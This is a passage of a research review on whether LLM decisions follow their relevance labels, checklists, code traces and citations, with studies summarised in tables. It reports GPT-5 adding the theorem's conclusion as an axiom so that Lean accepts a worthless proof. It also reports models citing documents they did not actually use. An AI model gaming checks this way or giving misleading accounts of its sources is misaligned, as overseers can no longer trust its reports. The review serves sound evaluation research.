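*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares seven techniques for controlling how models use a passage, on 11 models and three datasets: CounterFact (one-sentence facts), Natural Questions, and DRUID (claims to fact-check). Each passage is relevant and correct, relevant but in conflict with the expected answer, or irrelevant. A model scores a point if it gives the answer that a relevant passage supports or keeps its original answer when the passage is irrelevant.

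They also had Qwen2.5 32B label the passages and checked whether its labels correlated with these scores. For ordinary models, which never saw the labels, the correlations were between −0.15 and 0.15. They were this weak partly because nearly all the passages in some groups got the same label, which left little variation to correlate with the scores. But the correlation was still only 0.15 on the conflicting CounterFact passages, where about a fifth were labeled "relevant" and the rest "irrelevant".

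One of the seven techniques is a small pipeline in which a model call labels the passage and the label determines the next step. If the label is "irrelevant", the model answers without the passage. Otherwise, the model answers with the passage, another call checks whether the answer reflects it, and the model may then rewrite the answer. With this technique, the correlation on conflicting CounterFact passages rose to 0.41. On irrelevant passages from the other two datasets, it was −0.33 and −0.48, meaning that the model was more likely to abandon its original answer when the passage had been mistakenly labeled "relevant".

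The filter's effect is close to what exclusion alone would predict. GPT-4.1 normally kept its original answer for 52.2% of the irrelevant passages from Natural Questions. As a labeller, it correctly rejected 47.5% of them. If it kept its answer every time it rejected a passage, and at the usual rate otherwise, the result would be

0.475 + 0.525 × 0.522 ≈ 0.75,

and the actual figure was 76.0%.

The results for another model, Command A, show that the label is a poor guide to how the pipeline uses a passage it keeps. Command A labelled 99.9% of the conflicting CounterFact passages as relevant, so nearly all of them passed the filter. Its answers followed these passages 100% of the time without the pipeline but only 39.1% of the time with it. The checking and rewriting steps are the likely cause of the drop, which would not be visible in a log of the relevance labels.

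A model's memory can also affect the label itself. Labelling models were told to ignore their own knowledge, but they often gave feedback of the form "X is Y, not Z. Therefore, the context is irrelevant". Qwen2.5 7B recognised only 10.7% of the conflicting CounterFact passages as relevant, compared with 82.1% for GPT-4.1. When a filter makes this mistake, it removes evidence that contradicts the model's memory. Memory then in effect determines the answer, but the log lists the removed evidence as irrelevant. Stronger models may now make this mistake less often. Builders can check for it by giving the labeller passages that contradict well-known facts.

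A passage without real evidence can also lead to the right answer. For 244 of the supposedly irrelevant passages from Natural Questions, at least five of nine models switched to the correct answer after reading the passage. Some of these passages may have contained evidence that the original annotators missed. But in one case, the question was what weapon the grim reaper carries, and the passage was just the page heading "Scythe".

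### Flipping a label

The direct test of whether a label affects the decision is to change the label, leave the passage's text alone, and see whether the decision changes. No published study appears to have done this with the relevance labels of a working pipeline. *CUB* comes closest, but it compares whole techniques rather than changing individual labels.

The experiment is easy in a filter because changing "relevant" to "not relevant" removes the passage, so a leave-one-out test already flips the label. The opposite change restores a passage that the filter dropped. To measure a verifier's overall contribution, a builder could run the decider on a few hundred reports with and without the verifier's removals and count the decisions that differ. For the suicide-research pipeline, this count would complement the known agreement between its labels and human judgment.

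When the decider can see the labels, the tester should change only the label. For example, the housing office could keep the line about the stain but mark it "not relevant". If p(yes) falls, the label has some effect on the decider. If p(yes) stays the same, the decider may have ignored the label, or the stain may have been such strong evidence that the label didn't matter. Repeating the test with a weaker line, such as the one about fresh paint, would help to show which explanation is right.

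### What labels are good for

A person can check a relevance label by reading one passage and one question, without access to the pipeline. Testing whether the model that made the final decision used the passage requires that model, its exact prompt and often many runs. Asai and colleagues checked GPT-4's relevance labels by hand before training on them and found high agreement with human judgments. They then trained a smaller model to produce the labels, and it matched GPT-4 more than 90% of the time for most types of label.

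Human relevance labels are also a good general guide to which passages to provide. Zhang and colleagues found that each model did best with the passages that were useful to it, but did better with the passages people had marked as relevant than with those useful to a different model. This gives builders who expect to replace the model that makes the final decision a good reason to prefer human relevance labels.

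Labels also help to locate errors. *The RAT* (2026) uses one model to judge whether the retrieved documents are sufficient to answer the question and a separate model to judge the answer. If the documents are insufficient and the answer is wrong, the search is the first thing to fix. If the documents are sufficient but the answer is wrong, the fault probably lies in a later stage. A right answer from insufficient documents suggests that the model relied on memory or got lucky. Such cases deserve a closer look because the log will appear to show how the model reached the right answer.

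These diagnoses are only starting points. *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a case in which the document addressed the question and the model answered correctly, but the system scored zero because the answer used an alternative name that wasn't on the list of accepted answers.

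## Whether the decision follows an edited checklist, query or trace

Relevance labels still lack this kind of test, but Somov and colleagues have run it on checklists, table queries and step-by-step records of running code. They edited these structured intermediate outputs and checked whether 12 language models changed their final answers to match. People who build such systems often expect users to be able to make similar edits. A doctor might correct one item on a diagnostic checklist, or a teacher one line of a marking rubric, and expect the result to change accordingly.

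### Edits with one right answer

If a tester changes the meter reading in the damp pipeline to "normal", an unchanged answer proves little, because the stain alone might justify a yes. Somov and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule, C, turns the intermediate output into the decision. For example, if a grade is the number of rubric items marked True, changing one item from True to False must lower the grade by one.

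| Task and dataset | Input (X) | Intermediate output (M) | Edit | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry (RiceChem) | A student's answer | A True/False rubric | Flip items | 1,233 |
| Fact-checking (AVeriTeC) | A claim, with questions and explanations | True/False answers to the questions | Flip answers | 178 |
| Checking a statement against a table (TabFact) | The statement and the table | A query in a small query language | Swap columns or operators | 1,252 |
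| Predicting what code returns (CRUXEval) | A short Python function and its input | A trace, listing each variable's value line by line | Change a value | 788 |

The procedure has three steps:

1. The model reads X and writes both M and its decision.
2. The researchers compare M with the dataset's correct version. If M is wrong, they replace it with the correct one. If M is right, they introduce an error that changes the decision M implies.
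3. The model receives X again, followed by the edited M as if the model had just written it, and adds only the decision.

The last step is an open design, since the model still has X in its prompt. Somov and colleagues describe the set-up as a "front-door" structure, a term from Judea Pearl's work on causality for cases where, among other conditions, all of the input's influence passes through the mediator. That condition needs to be tested here, because the model could also use X directly.

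They report three scores. Writing M* for the edited output and Y* for the decision that follows it,

F_ID = share of cases in which Y = C(M),

F_OOD = share of cases in which Y* = C(M*),

F_Strong = share of cases in which both are true.

The labels stand for "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution". F_ID measures only whether the model's decision agrees with its own checklist, which could happen if the model derives both from the input. The researchers treat a large gap between F_ID and F_Strong as a sign that the model looks consistent but ignores edits.

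### Two chemistry answers

One of the rubric questions asks why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom, and its rubric has eight items. For one student, Qwen-3 8B marked seven items True and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed the item about how potential energy relates to ionization energy from True to False, and the model gave a 6.

For a second student, the model marked too many items True, and the researchers replaced its checklist with the correct one.

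| | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|
| Items the model marked True | 7 | 4 |
| Model's grade | 7 | 6 |
| Items marked True after the edit | 6 | 2 |
| Model's grade after the edit | 6 | 2 |
| Counts towards F_ID | Yes | No |
| Counts towards F_OOD | Yes | Yes |
| Counts towards F_Strong | Yes | No |

Somov and colleagues describe the second student's original checklist as supporting a 6, but only four of the items they print are marked True. By their rule, the model's first grade was inconsistent with its checklist. The model followed the correction perfectly, but the case still counts as a failure under F_Strong.

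### Results for 12 models

The models are open, come from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, and have 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. These are their average scores.

| Task | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong | Gap (F_ID − F_Strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Fact-checking | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Code traces | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
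| Table queries | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Somov and colleagues report an average gap of about 18 to 23 points on the first three tasks. The figures here are slightly higher and include all 12 models, while Somov and colleagues' fact-checking averages match those for the 11 smaller models.

The gap between F_ID and F_Strong overstates how often models ignore edits, because F_Strong requires two successes and F_ID only one. Suppose a model always relies on the checklist but applies the rule correctly only 80% of the time, with independent errors before and after the edit. Its F_ID is 0.80 and its F_Strong is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, so the gap is 0.16 even though the model never ignores the checklist. Falcon-3 3B shows the same effect on fact-checking, with a gap of 0.10 even though it agreed with its own checklists and the edited ones equally often (0.85).

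Comparing F_ID with F_OOD is therefore better. For grading, the average falls only from 0.63 to 0.58, so most of the 18-point gap comes from how F_Strong is defined. The average falls more for fact-checking and code traces, and individual models differ a lot.

| Model and task | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B, grading | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-3 32B, fact-checking | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
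| Qwen3-235B, code traces | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Llama-3.1 70B followed edited rubrics more often than its own. Qwen3-235B usually gave the output that its own trace implied, but rarely the one that an edited trace implied. When its output matched its trace before the edit, it followed the edit only about 22% of the time (0.16 / 0.74), compared with 91% for Llama-3.1 70B on grading.

Some of the low scores probably have causes other than unfaithfulness. On table queries, the average F_ID is 0.29 although there are only two possible answers. Random guessing would agree with a valid query about half the time, so many queries were probably invalid or unreadable. Qwen3-235B's fact-checking scores look unreliable for a similar reason. Its accuracy was 40% with the standard prompt and 0% with the most forceful one, also with two possible answers. The most likely cause is that the answer-extraction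 program often failed to find an answer.

### Corrections and introduced errors

Most models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. The difference was clearest for grading and table queries and smallest for fact-checking. Somov and colleagues conclude that edits change a right answer more reliably than they correct a wrong one. This is discouraging for the doctor and the teacher, who want to make corrections.

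But "repair" is slightly misleading here, because the model sees neither its earlier checklist nor its earlier answer in the last step. A correction run contains the original input and a correct checklist, which agree with each other, so it should be the easier of the two kinds of run. The main difference is that models receive corrections only in cases where they got M wrong, which are likely to be the ones they find hard. If a student's muddled answer leads a model to fill in the rubric wrongly, it may also lead the model to a wrong grade even when the model is given the correct rubric.

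The size of the edit may matter too. In the chemistry examples, the introduced error changed one item and the correction changed two. A fairer comparison would match the cases for difficulty and the number of items changed.

The same sorting of cases affects comparisons between models. When a model's traces are mostly correct, most edits to them introduce errors, while most edits to a weak model's traces are corrections. The two models' F_OOD scores are then based on different mixes of edits, and a strong model could score lower just because more of the edits to its traces introduced errors.

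### Inability or bypass

A model can fail to follow an edit because it took the answer from the input (a bypass) or because it tried to apply the rule and made a mistake. If an edit reduces the number of True items from seven to six, a grade of 7 suggests a bypass and a grade of 5 suggests a miscount. The scores count both as failures.

Somov and colleagues tried to remove the second cause by giving models a program that applies C. The model still writes the checklist or query, but then passes it to the program, whose result counts as the decision. They report results for eight models on three tasks, leaving out code traces. The gap fell below 0.03 in most cases. The main exceptions were two small models on grading, Gemma-2 2B (0.26) and Falcon-3 3B (0.18), which had trouble copying the rubric into the required format.

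They conclude from this that the gap is "largely computational". That doesn't follow, because using the program prevents both miscounting and bypassing the checklist. The program never receives the input, so once the model has copied the checklist correctly, the input can't affect the decision by another route. A model that had been bypassing its checklist would therefore improve as much as one that had been miscounting.

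The figures in this part of the paper also conflict with the main results. The gap for Qwen-3 8B on fact-checking is 0.63 here and 0.41 in the main table. The larger figure comes from an earlier version of the paper, which covered eight models and three datasets. The later version has new fact-checking scores, but the old ones are still in its discussion of the program. Some gaps changed a lot between versions, and the one for Qwen-3 1.7B fell from 0.62 to 0.17. The program still helped, but the claim that it helped most on fact-checking is based on the older scores.

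Changing the prompt is a better way to separate the two causes because the model still has to apply the rule itself. One prompt warned that someone might have altered the structured part and told the model to trust it over the input. A more forceful version called the structured part "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". Somov and colleagues found that stronger prompts helped only a little, but their averages cover only the eight smaller models. Three of the larger models show a different pattern in the full fact-checking table.

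| Fact-checking, F_OOD | Standard prompt | Most forceful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight smaller models | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.60 | 0.84 |

With the forceful prompt, Qwen-3 32B followed edited checklists as often as its own. It must already have been able to apply the rule for combining the answers into a verdict, so its failures under the standard prompt came mostly from not relying on the edited checklist. The fact-checking instructions don't state this rule, though. They require only that the verdict be based on the checklist, and the model has to infer the rule from examples.

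The evidence suggests that models bypass code traces too. In one of the paper's examples, the function returns y × 2, and an edit changes the last value in the trace, y, from 4 to 7. To follow the edit, the model only has to double 7, which is no harder than running the whole function. Qwen3-235B predicted the correct output for 71% of the functions, but it followed only about 15% of edited traces, whichever prompt it received. Among the Qwen models, F_ID on this task rose with size from 0.26 to 0.74, while F_OOD fell from 0.26 for the smallest model to 0.17 for the largest.

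Inability better explains the small models' results on grading. Even before any edits, Gemma-2 2B's grade matched its own rubric only 58% of the time. Models would also gain little by ignoring the rubric and grading the student's answer directly, since models without a rubric were right only 27% of the time. Larger models were better at counting the items and followed the edits well.

Somov and colleagues also used direct preference optimisation to train two models to prefer answers that follow the edited structure. They call the improvement substantial in their abstract, and it was for Qwen-3 8B on grading, where F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.73. The same model gained 7 points on both table queries and code traces, but went from 0.31 to 0.29 on fact-checking. Llama-3.1 8B gained 1 to 3 points on three tasks and 12 on code traces, where its results varied widely between training runs.

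### When ignoring an edit is good reasoning

In the code example, y is actually 4. If someone changes the trace to 7 and the model returns 8, it has correctly predicted the function's output, but the test counts this as unfaithful. The fact-checking edits have the same problem. The explanation supporting each answer stays in the prompt, so a flipped answer contradicts the text just above it. The standard prompt doesn't mention editing, and the altered checklist appears as the model's own work. A careful model could reasonably treat the altered item as its own mistake and go back to the evidence.

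In ordinary written reasoning, models often make a mistake in an intermediate step but still reach the correct answer. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) calls this "silent error correction".

This is a good objection to calling the models careless or disobedient, at least under the standard prompt. But it doesn't explain the failures on corrections, where the new checklist is right and agrees with the input, so a model has no good reason to reject it. It also doesn't explain why Qwen3-235B kept ignoring edited traces after the prompt told it to prioritize them.

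More importantly, the objection supports the model's judgment but doesn't show that the trace explains its answer. If the model returns 8 because it ran the function again, the trace ending in y = 7 doesn't explain the answer. The original trace, ending in y = 4, may not explain the original answer either, since the model could have run the function separately that time too.

Withholding X while keeping the edited M would help identify the cause. If Qwen3-235B then returned 14 for y = 7, it had been using X to bypass M. If it still failed, it either couldn't apply the rule or was relying on something else, such as its memory of similar functions. For code, the prompt would have to keep the function's last line, since the trace doesn't contain the instruction to double y.

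The results are therefore a warning about open designs, but they don't show that models ignore checklists in a bottleneck. They also don't transfer directly to pipelines such as the one for suicide reports. No fixed rule turns a handful of sentences into True or False, so there is no C(M*) to compare the decision with. A tester could still edit the sentences, but would have to judge how each edit should change the answer.

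### Newer models

All 12 models date from 2024 or 2025, and nine of them have 14 billion parameters or fewer. Somov and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning to make the comparison fair. Nobody appears to have repeated the full test on models released in 2026, which are far more capable. These should make fewer mistakes in applying a rule, but they are also better at solving a task directly from the input, which makes it easier to bypass the intermediate step.

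*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) reports a related experiment in which GPT-4.1 had to return a classification label in a fixed format. The category definitions appeared only in the description of that format. Adding a field for reasoning before the label raised accuracy from 77% to 98%, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored at or near 100% without the field. Writing out reasoning therefore affected GPT-4.1's labels, but nobody edited the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether the labels would have followed such edits.

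*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) reports the closest test on stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The pipeline answers logic puzzles written in English. In the first stage, the model translates the premises into axioms and the conclusion into a theorem in Lean, a proof-checking language. The second stage receives the original puzzle and this translation, which it is supposed to leave unchanged, and writes the complete code, including a proof. Lean then checks the code.

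GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analysed, it added the conclusion as an axiom, which makes the proof worthless. It tended to do this after other attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first stage.

A log that kept only the first stage's translation would therefore misrepresent some of GPT-5's proofs, because Lean accepted them even though they used different axioms from the translation. A program can catch this by comparing the axioms before and after the second stage, which is how Kim and colleagues found the 107 cases. It would be safer still to have the model write only the proof and let a program attach it to the original axioms.

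The position of an edit also matters. Garcia (2026) found in *The Last Word Often Wins* that tests that corrupt a model's reasoning largely measure where the answer appears. When Garcia removed only the final answer line from worked mathematics solutions, Qwen 2.5-3B's sensitivity to corruption near the end fell by a factor of about 19. Checklists largely avoid this problem because no single item contains the grade. The table queries are still vulnerable to it because each must end in "=True" or "=False", and a model could copy that ending instead of working out the query.

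### Letting a program decide

If a fixed rule exists, the simplest way to make the decision follow M is to have an ordinary program apply the rule. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) built a method on this idea in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, partly because a model had written "The answer is 0" after its working on a toy sales problem reached a total of $200.

In their method, a language model first translates the question into code, with plain English comments that break the problem into smaller questions. An ordinary program, the solver, then runs the code to get the answer. Suppose a car park has three cars and two more arrive. The model writes one line that sets the starting number to 3, another that sets the arrivals to 2, and a third that adds them, and the solver returns 5. Changing the 2 to a 4 is certain to change the answer to 7.

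The method can also show some of the facts the model learned in training. When asked whether an apple would sink in water, the model writes code that sets the apple's density to about 0.75 and water's to 1, and returns yes only if the apple is denser. Because the densities are in the code, a reader can check them.

The method beat ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten datasets when it used Codex, a model for writing code. These results are old, and the tasks, such as school mathematics and family relationships, translate well into code.

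A strict rule can make answers worse when the translation is poor. Somov and colleagues also tested 11 of the models without an intermediate output, so their data allow a comparison for those models.

| Average accuracy | No intermediate output | Model writes M, then decides | Model writes M, program decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| Fact-checking | 82% | 61% | 52% |
| Table queries | 41% | 47% | 25% |

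On fact-checking, the models did best when they judged the claim directly. Requiring a checklist lowered scores by 21 points, and making the verdict depend on the checklist alone lowered them by another 9. Some of this may be due to formatting errors, especially on table queries, where 25% is far worse than guessing. But part of the loss is to be expected, because a program can't recover from a wrong item in the checklist, whereas a model that still sees the evidence sometimes can. Kim and colleagues also found that splitting the task lowered accuracy. On one set of puzzles, GPT-5 got 85% right in a single pass and 70% with two stages.

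The loss of accuracy may be worth accepting for a housing office that has to justify its decisions. A model could fill in a short checklist of signs of damp, and a program could answer yes if, say, at least two of four signs are present. Anyone could then see which items decided the case. The office would first need to measure how many more mistakes this method makes than a model that reads the whole report.

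### What the translation leaves unexplained

A solver guarantees only that the second stage computes the answer from the code. Lyu and colleagues state in a footnote that they don't claim the first stage, translation, is interpretable, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* project page lists its interpretability as a challenge. In the car park example, the code fully explains how 3 and 2 became 5, but not why the model wrote those lines. A model could decide on 5 first and then write code that produces it, much as a selector can decide first and then pick matching sentences.

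The English comments are less certain than the code to show how the answer was computed, because the solver skips them. In their main experiments, Lyu and colleagues didn't require the comments to match the code. A comment could describe subtracting the cars that left while the line below it adds them. A reader who can't follow Python would take the comment as the explanation, although it had no effect on the result.

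*Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system for logic problems, describes its reasoning as guaranteed to be faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition mixes up faithfulness and correctness. If the model translates "all" as "some", the solver works on a different problem from the one the user asked about, but its steps still explain exactly how the system reached its answer.

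Such errors can be hard to see. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, a puzzle contained the phrase "a design by Max", meaning one that Max had created. DeepSeek-R1 translated it as a design that Max adores, and a model checking the translations missed the mistake. In another case, the puzzle gave the location of a competition, and the solution needed an extra rule to connect winning at that location with winning the competition. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that treating the location as the event "would make the theorem trivial", but it did so anyway, and Lean accepted the proof.

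*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that small translation errors can badly affect the results of solver-based systems, and that lost information can make a problem unsolvable. It also describes a system that generates several translations and takes a majority vote. *VeriTrans* (2026) adds a round-trip check, which turns the formal version back into ordinary language and compares it with the original. Both methods can catch mistranslations, but neither tests what led the model to write the translation.

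To investigate that, a tester has to change the input and run the translator again, as with a selector that may have decided first.

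## Whether cited sources were used

Many RAG systems cite a document that supposedly supports each statement in an answer. The model usually writes the citation with the statement or after it, so editing the citation, as Somov and colleagues edited checklists, would show little about whether the source influenced the statement. Researchers instead edit the documents and check whether the answer and its citations change.

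### Correct citations and faithful ones

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

One example is a question about the capital of Germany. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and document 2 states that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" every time.

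| Where the model got "Berlin" | Document it cites | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Memory | 1 | Yes | No |
| Memory | 2 | No | No |

Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then cites a document that fits. This can produce the same text as a faithful citation, so a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the model used the document.

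The paper's published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), illustrates another case, where the model uses a document that doesn't contain the answer, such as a note that Bonn is no longer the capital. Citing the note would be faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense because the note influenced the answer, but not by Wallat and colleagues' definition, which also requires the cited document to support the answer.

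Some systems write the whole answer, then search for documents to support it. Wallat and colleagues consider those citations unfaithful by design. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with citing while writing and found a trade-off between coverage and correctness, neither of which measures faithfulness.

### The planted-text test

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained for RAG. They used questions from Natural Questions and gave the model the five best passages from a search of Wikipedia. The model then worked in four steps:

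1. It predicted which passages were relevant.
2. It predicted which passages it should cite.
3. It wrote an answer without citations.
4. It wrote the answer again with citations.

The list of passages to cite comes before the answer, but the model could still settle on an answer first, as a selector can.

The researchers took a short statement from an answer, usually two to four tokens (words or parts of words) such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a different document, and ran the model again. A few loose words at the end of a document are not evidence, so the researchers treated a citation of the altered document as a sign of post-rationalization.

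| Document that received the words | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% (116 of 936) |
| One the model had labelled relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Every run behind the 57% figure included a document that the researchers had doctored to attract a citation, and 57% is how often that document was cited. They did not test whether the citations in the original answers were faithful. The figure is easy to misread, partly because the researchers wrote in their abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) wrongly presents it as a share of the citations in current systems.

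The 57% figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of unfaithful citations, because the test can err in both directions. Suppose Command R+ took "Emperor penguin" from document 1 and cited it. If it later also cites a doctored document 4, the test counts this as post-rationalization, although the original citation was faithful. If it instead answered from memory, cited document 1 because the words matched, and then did not cite the doctored document, the test would miss the unfaithful citation.

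The test is better evidence about how the model places its citations. If a few words with no factual context can lead the model to cite a passage, a citation is a poor guide to where the model read something. The same trick worked far less often with random documents, so topic clearly matters as well as matching words. A passage about large penguins that ends in "Emperor penguin" might also mislead a human reader.

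### Adding a control

Wallat and colleagues did not measure how often the model would have cited the same documents if nothing had been planted in them. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added this control and repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation at the end of each sentence and planted four consecutive words from the sentence.

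In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

Their measure is

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | nothing planted).

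In the main version of the test, they planted the words in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. The control rate here is zero, which they could work out without new runs. Deleting the planted words restores the original prompt, and because the model always picked its most likely next word, it would repeat its original answer, which did not cite the passage for that sentence. For passages borrowed from a different question, they had to measure the control rate, and it was only 0.2%.

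| Dataset | Retrieved but uncited passage | Passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The control made the biggest difference when the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. When they counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, the model cited the doctored passage in 79% to 90% of cases. With nothing planted the rate was 100%, because they had picked passages that the answer already cited. Planting the words therefore lowered the rate by 10 to 21 points, so the high rate isn't by itself evidence of post-rationalization. When they counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the attributable rate was 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues also looked for citations attached to the particular statement, so the problem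 with counting citations anywhere needn't affect their 55%.

Khan and Bhuyan write that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. This misreads the rate in the same way as the 57% was misread. Their control removes citations that would have occurred anyway, but the rate still describes what happens after someone plants words in a passage. They also point out that the model may have been following its instructions when it moved its citations. The prompt told it to use only the numbered passages, and the doctored passage did contain the planted words. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

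### Search agents trained on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all built on the same Qwen model. Their developers trained them by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its searches, but none of the agents was rewarded for citing the right passage.

The training brought no detectable improvement. Across the four datasets, the agents' attributable rates differed from the original model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points. A higher rate is worse, and the only statistically clear difference was a 3.0-point increase for R-Search on RAGTruth. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, but a smaller improvement could have been missed.

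The researchers gave all the models the same five passages and did not let the agents search, so that they could compare the models on equal terms. The agents had learned to search repeatedly and to write in a different format, which may be why Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. The agents' citations might be better or worse when they do their own searching.

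### Why 57% became 14%

Both studies used Natural Questions and planted words in retrieved passages that the model had not cited, yet their rates were 57% and 14%.

One reason is that Wallat and colleagues counted only the runs in which the new answer still contained the planted statement, which were 63% to 70% of the total. Khan and Bhuyan counted every run, which would lower the 57% to between 36% and 40%. They also show that checking whether the answer contains the statement is less informative than it seems. Even with nothing planted, the chosen words reappeared in 60% to 74% of the answers, because the model tended to write the same thing again.

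The citation rule probably matters too. Qwen could cite only one passage per sentence, so it could cite the doctored passage only by dropping the original. Command R+ could cite several documents for the same statement, so it could keep the original citation and add the doctored one. The studies also used different models, prompts and planted words, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Even with the same model and prompt, the rate on HAGRID was five times the rate on RAGTruth, so neither study gives a rate that applies to RAG in general.

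### The false-fact test

Planting leaves the answer's real source alone. Wallat and colleagues also proposed altering the relevant fact in the cited document, which should change the statement or force the model to find it elsewhere. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, built a test on this idea:

1. Find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages.
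2. Replace it with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again. If the model gives the false number, it used the passages. If it gives the original one, it used its memory.

They discard most answers that contain neither number or both, and any case in which the question itself contains the number.

Qwen2.5-7B was given passages altered to say that Apple made the first iPhone in 1967, and it answered 1967 when asked for the year. When the passages were altered to say that the Seljuk Empire began in 1866, it gave the true year, 1037, but still cited two of them.

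| Model | Answers from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% |

The rate tends to rise with size among the Qwen models, presumably because larger models have memorized more. Other factors matter too, since Llama's rate is nearly double that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

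All the models above 1.5 billion parameters cited a source for at least 89% of their answers from memory, about as often as for answers from the passages. The presence of a citation therefore does not indicate where the answer came from. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) found a similar gap in legal reasoning in *Cited but Not Consulted*. Models named the correct legal authority in 67% to 100% of outputs, but swapping it for an unrelated one changed between 0% and 77% of verdicts.

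The false-fact rates depend a lot on how false the new fact is.

| Distance from the true year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the usual setting) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is right to reject an absurd date, just as it is right to ignore a false value in a code trace. Abbas and colleagues accept this and describe what they measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. They think the smallest date changes come closest to a real test of where an answer came from, because the changed dates are at least plausible.

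The prompt also affects how often a model answers from memory. Qwen2.5-7B did so 5.4% of the time with no worked examples in the prompt and 12.6% of the time with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

An early version of the test gave much higher rates because it left the passages' titles unedited. A passage might say 2029 under the title "2016 Summer Olympics", so a model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title. Human annotators exposed the problem when they disagreed with the automatic labels. Editing the titles too, and dropping cases where the question contained the number, cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Substitution tests on pipelines need to check for similar leaks in file names, summaries and earlier stages' outputs.

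Abbas and colleagues suggest that such leaks are the main reason their rates are lower than those of Wallat and colleagues. That seems doubtful, because Wallat and colleagues added words to documents rather than replacing facts that could survive elsewhere. Abbas and colleagues also give a simpler explanation, which is that the tests count different events. Planting counts misplaced citations, while substitution counts answers that contradict the passages.

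### A model that objects

Qwen2.5-14B often gave the false number but also mentioned the one it remembered and said the source looked wrong. The test had no category for this response. For example, when the passages were altered to say that the last season of the television show *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, the model gave a date in 2029 but warned that the information might be wrong. Such objections made up 25.7% of its records, compared with 0.9% for Llama and almost none for the smaller Qwen models.

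The researchers count these answers as coming from the passages because the model reports the false number. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate of answering from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%. Either choice is a little awkward, because the model clearly used both the passage and its memory. These answers are the test's best outcome for a reader, because they reveal a conflict that a citation alone would not show.

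The model objected in 7.9% of records even when the false year was only 2 to 5 years from the true one, so impossible dates don't explain all the objections. Newer models may well object more often, which would make a test that sorts every answer into "passage" or "memory" less useful. The substitution needs only a model's text output, so researchers could run it on closed models too.

### Checking whether the source supports the answer

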